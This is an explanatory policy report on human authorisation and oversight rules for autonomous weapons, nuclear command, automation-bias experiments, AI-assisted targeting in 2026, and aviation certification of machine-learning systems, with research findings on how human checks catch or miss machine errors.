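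The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive, requires military AI to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that fired first and accepted corrections afterwards could meet that definition, so the term would be a poor substitute for the directive's present clauses. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, even if the company disagrees with how a commander uses it.

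### When time runs out or the link fails

The original 2012 directive limited only how long an engagement could take. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area is new, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area. He also notes that the requirement for testing and training is now weaker. They once had to "ensure" that weapons stayed within their limits, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

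A designer might enforce the limits with a timer and a map boundary. When the timer expires or the munition reaches the boundary, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Getting input requires a working radio link, so a jammed munition can only end the attack. The boundary also works only if the munition measures its position correctly, and an enemy who can jam the radio may also be able to falsify satellite navigation signals.

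In the 2012 edition, the U.S. Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition omits this rule. A drone that began choosing its own targets whenever its link failed would still normally need senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode. But that exclusion depends on how the designers intend the weapon to function, whereas testers could check the old rule by cutting the link and observing what the drone did.

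Even the old rule let a weapon finish an attack on a target that an operator had chosen. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact. If a bus then pulled up beside the target in the last seconds before impact, nobody could call off the attack.

The gap is wider for supervised weapons. The 2012 directive exempted them from senior review when they defended crewed bases and vehicles, which, Scharre explains, meant that people had to be close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text dropped this condition, so the operator may now be elsewhere and depend entirely on the link. The directive treats degraded communications as a possible cause of failure and requires that supervisors be able to intervene when a weapon fails. It does not state that the weapon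 should cease fire when the link drops, though a cautious designer would conclude that it should.

Lost links are also a main reason militaries want autonomy. Lethal autonomous weapons could operate where jamming keeps traditional systems from working, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If every weapon had to hold fire without a link, an enemy could disarm a fleet of drones with a jammer.

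### Guards, arming switches and confirmations

The Pentagon's human engineering standard, *MIL-STD-1472H* (2020), sets design rules for all kinds of military equipment. Directive 3000.09 requires the use of the system safety standard but not this one, so a supplier's obligation to follow *MIL-STD-1472H* usually comes from a contract.

Many of its rules aim to prevent accidental activation. A designer can recess a switch, make it stiffer, or put it under a guard that the operator has to lift. An interlock gives stronger protection because the switch works only after the operator makes an extra movement or uses another control.

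Separate arming and release controls prevent a weapon from firing until the crew have armed it and then pulled the trigger. Suppose a crew knock the trigger by accident on one flight in 10,000, and the arming switch equally often. If the two accidents are independent, both happen on only one flight in 100 million. But if the crew arm the weapon at take-off to save time later, an accidental launch could happen on one flight in 10,000. The arming switch protects people only while it is off, so crews should arm as late as they can.

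The standard also calls for operators to confirm commands that could do serious or irreversible harm. As on the ETCS screen, confirmation catches slips better than mistaken beliefs. An operator who has picked the wrong truck has some chance of noticing if the prompt repeats the target's position, but almost none if it only requires a second click.

Indicator lights must also show what the equipment has done, not merely where the operator has set the control. A "safe" light wired to the arming switch would be lit even if the switch had moved and the release mechanism had not. Designers also may not use the absence of a signal to mean that something is ready, because a burnt-out bulb would look the same. The green flags on the Welsh signallers' screen failed in a similar way.

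### Why flying and firing have separate permissions

NATO's STANAG 4586 is a standard for connecting drones to ground stations, including those of other countries. It defines five levels of interoperability. At levels 1 and 2, a station only receives data from the drone's sensors, indirectly at level 1 and directly at level 2. At level 3 the station controls the payload, at level 4 the aircraft in flight, and at level 5 launch and recovery. Weapons count as payload, as cameras do, and a station can request control of particular payloads without requesting control of the aircraft.

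Separating the camera, flight and weapon controls lets an army unit on the ground temporarily use a drone's camera without being able to fly the drone or fire its missiles. It also makes a fault or software update in one function less likely to affect another. The Predator at Nogales crashed after a lever that had controlled a camera began controlling the fuel valve, and a lever that could switch from steering to firing would be more dangerous.

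The commands are separate, but one person may still give both. On the MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, the pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, while a sensor operator aims the camera and the targeting laser. The sensor operator can object, but the work is divided mainly because it is too much for one person.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a drone crew are watching a pickup truck that may be carrying rockets towards a friendly base. The drone has a laser-guided missile, which flies to the spot the laser marks.

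| Step | Decision that policy leaves to people | What the equipment enforces | How to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission | Commander decides the area, purpose and limits on force | Nothing | Refuse the mission |
| Choose the target | Crew select the truck, perhaps after software has pointed it out | Nothing | Keep watching |
| Clear the attack | Commander or a controller on the ground approves it by voice | Nothing | Withhold clearance or call an abort |
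| Arm | Pilot turns on the arming switch | Trigger has no effect before this | Switch back to safe |
| Release | Pilot pulls the trigger | Missile will not launch unless armed and ready | Do not pull |
| Guide | Sensor operator keeps the laser on the truck | Warhead stays safe until the missile is clear of the aircraft | Move the laser to empty ground |

The equipment does not enforce the steps where people make the most important judgments. It can check that the pilot has armed the missile, but not that a controller has approved the attack. Recordings and discipline deter mistakes, but a pilot who misheard could still fire, just as a train driver who misheard could still select the ETCS override.

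One clearance may also cover several attacks. US doctrine for air attacks close to friendly troops has three types of control. Under types 1 and 2, a controller on the ground clears each attack. Under type 3, the controller can clear several attacks within one engagement, subject to stated restrictions, and the pilots decide on each release.

The crew can still intervene after launch, but only briefly. Suppose the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, and a cyclist comes into view beside the truck after ten. If the satellite link delays the picture and the command by two seconds in total, and the crew need four seconds to react, the missile has four seconds left to turn away. If the link fails during the flight, the crew can no longer intervene.

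The directive does not cover the missile in this example because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including laser-guided ones. It does cover "fire and forget" missiles, although their crews may be unable to call off an attack after launch.

Some weapons need human approval to attack only because their users require it. Anduril, a US defence company, sells Altius drones that can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. A restriction in procedures or software settings is a weaker guarantee than one in the wiring because it is much easier to remove in wartime.

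### When there is no time to ask

Every added step takes time, and a ship under attack has little. A missile detected 25 km away and travelling at 900 metres per second will arrive in about 28 seconds. If the ship needs eight seconds to track it and must launch an interceptor at least ten seconds before impact, the crew have about ten seconds to decide. A sailor who takes four seconds to confirm each shot can approve two in that time. If four missiles arrive together, even a sailor with perfect judgment won't have time to approve shots at the other two.

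Operators usually authorise limits in advance. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how crews of US Navy ships with the Aegis air defence system can program rules about which threats the system may engage. In its most automatic setting, the system fires without further approval. But the ship cannot launch any weapon until someone inserts a physical key and turns it to green. Turning the key to red disables the weapons in hardware, regardless of any software command. The crew can therefore release the weapons once for the whole battle and still withdraw that release. An uncrewed ship would have nobody aboard to turn the key, so a command to stop would have to arrive by radio.

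A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that people exercise their judgment mainly by authorising force before a weapon is deployed, and predicts that this will matter more as US forces prepare to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. The argument is strong for missile defence. Few harmless objects approach a warship at 900 metres per second, so a limit on speed and direction excludes most innocent targets and will be just as valid an hour later.

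Targets on land change faster. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If the tanks moved at 30 km/h, they could be anywhere within 10 km of where the scouts saw them, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. An advance permission should expire before the information it was based on goes out of date. For the swarm, that would mean a time limit of a few minutes, after which the drones return or a person checks the target again.

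### Nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for nuclear weapons, but other US rules have controlled them closely for decades. The Pentagon's safety standards call for "positive measures" against accidental and deliberate unauthorised use. Engineers summarise the aim as "always/never", meaning that the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. These two requirements conflict because each added safeguard could fail and stop the weapon from working when the order is genuine.

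Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects well against one person who is confused, coerced or malicious, but it offers little protection if both collude or both believe a false order.

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone with authority releases the code. This interlock enforces the authorisation rule and protects against use by people who have the weapon but not the authority to use it. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, some of which were at allied bases.

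These safeguards are the strictest human authorisation rules in the three sectors, but they apply to carrying out an order, not to the decision to give one. The president alone makes that decision. Officers must confirm that the order is genuine and may refuse an illegal one, but no second person has to agree with it.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. This statement of policy is law but carries no penalty.

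In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two governments had said so together. The statement is not a treaty, and it does not define control or provide any way to check compliance. Inspectors would also find it hard to verify what software in a command centre does. The statement still has some value, because either government would now have to contradict its own president's statement to defend an automated launch system.

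The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would go further and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association reports that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban, like the committee's other rules on human judgment, had no legal force in early December 2026.

The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. It also focuses on the decision itself, whereas the 2022 policy included the actions that inform it. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack and the president, with ten minutes to decide, accepted the response it recommended, the launch would probably not violate the draft's ban, because a human would have made the decision.

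## Do required human checks catch errors?

In experiments, people who review a machine's advice catch some of its errors but miss many others, even when the correct information is on the same screen. Military crews have trusted a machine that was wrong, and have also misread one that was largely right.

### The rubber-stamp objection

Critics object that a required approval may be only a rubber stamp. To stop an error, a person must have time to check, do the check, have information that reveals the error, and be free to refuse. If each of these conditions held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the person would stop only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

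The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a scenario in which several of the conditions are doubtful. An officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. Analysts the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The officer may refuse, but has very little basis for doing so.

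If the strike goes wrong, the officer will probably take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) urges designers of military decision aids to consider accountability when designing the interface.

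Despite this objection, a human check that stops 41% of errors is still worth having if it takes little time and money, as long as designers don't assume it stops 99% when they design the rest of the system.

### Watching a machine that usually works

People are poor at watching for rare events even without automation. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

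An automated aid can make this worse. *Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flying task. They kept a target centred with a joystick, reported their position at waypoints and watched a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

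The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89 out of 100. The students underestimated how reliably it announced events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. They evidently knew that the aid made mistakes but often failed to check it anyway. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors.

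Holding people accountable does not reliably make them catch more errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing confirming signs, so a crew's account of what they checked may be unreliable evidence for investigators.

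### Approving, vetoing and supervising several vehicles

Engineers call an authorisation rule "management by consent" and a veto rule "management by exception". Heath Ruff and colleagues compared the two with manual control in a 2002 experiment, in which people supervised one, two or four simulated drones. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied whether software should give an operator data or an answer. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose missiles for new targets, using paper mock-ups of a screen. One version showed only the data, and the other also highlighted suggested solutions.

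More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and it could lead to automation bias. Cummings and Guerlain therefore wanted software to rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, but to leave as much of the final choice as possible to the operator. An operator might know, for instance, that intelligence officers expected another target to appear soon, which the software could not take into account. Cummings and Guerlain warned that an operator given a finished answer may accept it, whether the software waits for consent or allows only a short time for a veto.

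The number of vehicles matters too. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for the most that one person can handle. If each vehicle can run for a time N without attention and each interaction takes a time I, the limit is

N/I + 1.

If each drone needs one minute of attention after every ten minutes alone, one operator can handle at most 10/1 + 1 = 11 drones. Later versions of the formula add W, the time a vehicle waits while the operator is busy or working out what is happening. An average wait of one minute lowers the limit to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

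In a later experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16. The results suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. An operator with 11 of the drones in the first example would be busy all the time, so a cautious planner would assign no more than seven. The missiles mostly flew themselves, so regulators should not copy these numbers into rules for delivery drones, but they could require companies to measure how busy their flight coordinators are.

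### Reviewing an AI system's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, randomly right or wrong, from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

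A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it. But the curve doesn't show how often deferring leads them into error, because a person who is wrong should switch to correct advice.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), measured errors directly. It gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, a model that adjusts for differences between the groups predicts error rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

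The cadets seem to have resisted bad advice better than the public, but not necessarily because of their training. They had volunteered for the study, and took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Each round had only two possible answers, so the public did little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap in resisting bad advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

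The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, it counts 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total of about 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If it did include all those rounds, many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already given the same answer and had no reason to switch.

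### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in similar studies that did find it. Many participants in the other studies were online workers who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

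Laboratory tasks may also make people look more vigilant than they would be in service. An experimenter has to plant many errors in an hour to get a result, and each one a participant notices is a reminder to keep checking. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, whereas a good operational system might fail once in several months. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

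Students identifying pictures also lack a real crew's procedures, experience with the equipment and fear of killing somebody. These differences could make a crew better or worse at catching errors. Experience may teach a crew which alarms are usually false, but it may also lead them to dismiss a true one. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

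### When the machine was wrong, and when it was largely right

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. The battery crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

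On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile-defence system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq campaign allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired few missiles. The board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one. If the software mistook one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would therefore raise about four false alarms for every real one. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

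The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. They believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US Navy found from the ship's recordings that its Aegis air defence system had tracked the aircraft climbing and received a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported a descent and a military code. Fogarty thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

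Aegis supplied data that pointed to an airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The display made the crew's task harder than it should have been because the large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether it was rising or falling.

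The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby US frigate had already judged that it was not a threat, but neither view changed the decision.

More human involvement might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have addressed the error on the Vincennes, where people already made the decision to fire. An interlock could in principle have blocked a launch against an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but an enemy who learned of it could have disguised an attack by transmitting that code. A clear warning that the data contradicted the crew's judgement would probably have been a better safeguard.

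### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The Pentagon has confirmed that it used AI extensively in its 2026 campaign against Iran. In a statement to a House subcommittee in May, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps users find targets, and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said that they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" may refer only to some steps. He gave no figures for wrong recommendations or for recommendations that people refused.

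Maven also leaves far fewer people who could notice a mistake. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an analysis from the Canadian think tank CIGI. That averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to review each target. Seven teams working in parallel could spend ten minutes on each, and planners may have approved many before the war began.

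Most of the public argument has been about a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. CIGI reports at least 157 deaths, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports at least 175. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. The claim that AI chose the school remains an allegation. CIGI writes that later reporting suggests the likely cause was outdated intelligence rather than AI itself.

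House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. A Pentagon official told NBC News that the incident was under investigation. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a human check could easily have failed, as it did on the Cambrian lines. A reviewer who compared the target with the same outdated file would have found no mismatch.

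Some people with access to the programme say that humans remain in charge. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. An unnamed source told The Independent that Claude, the Anthropic AI model that Maven uses, did not decide what to strike. Both may be true, but neither statement covers how much time reviewers had or what they could see.

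Claims about Israel's Lavender system in Gaza are also disputed. The magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff sometimes approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless, as The Cove recounts, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong.

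Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission's witness list includes researchers and human rights group representatives, but nobody from the Pentagon. The hearing is therefore better evidence of the witnesses' concerns than of how often reviewers missed errors in Iran.

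Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules for it. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn want more information first. In November, their *Questions for Congress* (2026) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

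### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some evidence supports training, but the type matters. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, with an aid that again gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of these. Those whose trainers told them that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it did reduce the number significantly, to 2.59. These students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and their training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

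The same experiment tested two popular remedies, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and adding a second crew member, and neither made a significant difference. The second crew member, a student, also had arithmetic problems to do, so someone with no other task might have helped more. An extra person can also make it unclear who is supposed to be checking. For air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors, and controllers' heavy workload, as ways oversight may fail.

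This weakens the case for one of The Cove's proposals, a second authority for certain AI-recommended strikes. The second officer would need different information from the first, or at least enough time to examine the first officer's information. The Cove also proposes five questions for the legal adviser, including whether the target looks lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That is a good question, but The Cove offers the set as an untested draft for units to try.

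The evidence for giving people more time is less direct. People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment switched answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in the time allowed. The Patriot and Vincennes crews had little time, but they also had other problems. More time helps only if people use it to check something. A ship's crew under missile attack can't take longer, but planners can often wait another hour before striking a building.

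Changing how people get advice looks more promising than adding warnings. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the process less. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered before seeing the advice, so their results may understate how often people would defer if the advice came first.

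Independent information is necessary to catch some errors, but people may not use it. In Skitka's first experiment, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they could see perfectly accurate gauges. Several sources can also agree and be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos wants people to keep making such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

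Measuring how often operators refuse recommendations would be an easy first step, but the refusal rate is hard to interpret. If operators refuse 20 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have caught all 20 bad ones, or they may have refused 20 good ones and approved 20 bad ones. Telling these cases apart requires finding out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, which is difficult when a strike has buried the evidence.

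Planting errors is a clearer way to test whether human checks catch them. Airport security managers already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice them. Armed forces could plant false targets in exercises, and railways could plant errors in simulators. If operators caught 45 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. For the Cambrian display to be safe, its signallers had to catch at least 99% of errors. To show that rate with 95% confidence, operators would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row.

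## Can machine learning and language models be used under these rules?

A safety case normally traces each behaviour of a system to a written requirement, so a measured catch rate is unusual evidence. Engineers must rely much more on measured performance with machine learning, because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. Regulators have begun to accept machine learning for functions that do little harm when they fail. Language models are harder to assure, but experiments with drones suggest that conventional software can contain some of their mistakes.

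### Why a learned model breaks the usual proof

If a train must brake when it exceeds its speed limit, an engineer can point to the lines of code that compare its speed with the limit, and a tester can check them. A neural network that recognises people on the track has no such lines. Its developers supply labelled images, and a training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. The requirement to recognise people does not specify the value of any particular weight.

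The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that the links between requirements and design "are broken" in a machine-learning system. Analysts also struggle to list the ways such a system could fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

A common measure of testing, how much of a program the tests have run, also fails for neural networks. Every input runs through all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% and prove almost nothing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

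A trained model with fixed weights normally gives consistent outputs for similar inputs. The main worry is an input unlike anything in the training data. The FAA therefore separates "learned" AI, which developers fix before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test a fixed version and later test its replacement. The FAA treats AI that keeps learning as a research topic, because nobody could approve each version before it flew.

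### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI by how authority is divided between the software and the person using it. EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper, explains the sub-levels:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
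| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the person | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Watches remotely and steps in when alerted |
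| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

A person still releases each action at level 1. From level 2 the software can act first, and the person can at most veto what it does. The levels also don't match EU drone law well, under which an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A level 3A drone would probably not count as autonomous under that definition, although its software has full authority.

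EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants them to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

### Draft rules and an unfinished standard

None of EASA's AI guidance is binding yet. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Earlier issues covered AI levels 1 and 2. Issue 03 adds level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

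When an AI's outputs can't be traced to requirements, EASA would have developers define the conditions it can handle, such as certain weather and light, and show that it performs well within them. This partly makes up for the missing traceability, but somebody has to notice when conditions fall outside those limits. For level 3, the person could intervene remotely, or an independent "operational oversight system" could monitor the AI and constrain or override it. EASA would also allow a slightly lower assurance level for an AI that clearly makes flying safer overall, but never where its failure could be catastrophic.

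The formal rulemaking is further behind. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September summary of its AI work lists only the first proposal.

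Developers also need a standard that regulators can accept as a means of compliance. The candidate is ED-324, which EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are writing together. It would add a process for collecting data, training a model and checking it, before the usual software and hardware standards apply. EUROCAE's list of deliverables, *WG-114*, still shows ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. An older version of the list gave the end of 2025, and by August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026. By then, one ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, according to the working group's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

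The first issue of the standard will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and do not change afterwards. Aviation grades functions by design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The 2025 draft went no higher than level C, so it could not support a learned function whose failure might bring down an airliner. The standard could be more useful for small drones, because the FAA writes that level D may be enough there even for a system that could cause loss of control.

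The draft also excludes human factors, which EUROCAE plans to examine in a separate report. A developer could therefore follow ED-324 and still give the pilot a confusing display. The safety of a level 1 system depends largely on what the pilot does with its advice, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the system is safe. Some separation of the two subjects is still reasonable, because specialists in training data are rarely specialists in cockpit design.

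### Starting with advice that does little harm

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations.

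The project shows that existing regulations can accommodate a neural network, but an altitude recommendation is an easy case. A pilot has time to consider it, and a poor recommendation would usually waste fuel. An instruction to avoid another aircraft within ten seconds would give the pilot much less chance to check it.

Unlike EASA, the FAA objects to describing humans and AI as teammates. In its roadmap, it tells engineers to treat AI as a tool, because a pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, and because a tool cannot be responsible for anything. The designer remains responsible for ensuring that the software meets its requirements. This rule is useful for assigning blame, but it does not establish how much authority the tool should have.

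The FAA also doubts whether ED-324 puts enough weight on the finished model rather than the process of making it. It expects developers to measure properties such as the model's error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions of use. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the agency gives no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its own roadmap. However, research on the most critical functions has started. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops safety arguments for level A software that aligns an aircraft with a runway.

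### Can a camera replace the driver's eyes?

The obvious use of machine learning on the railway is to recognise people and objects on the track when nobody is at the front of the train. Train protection does not need it, because the interlocking and ETCS already control where trains may go.

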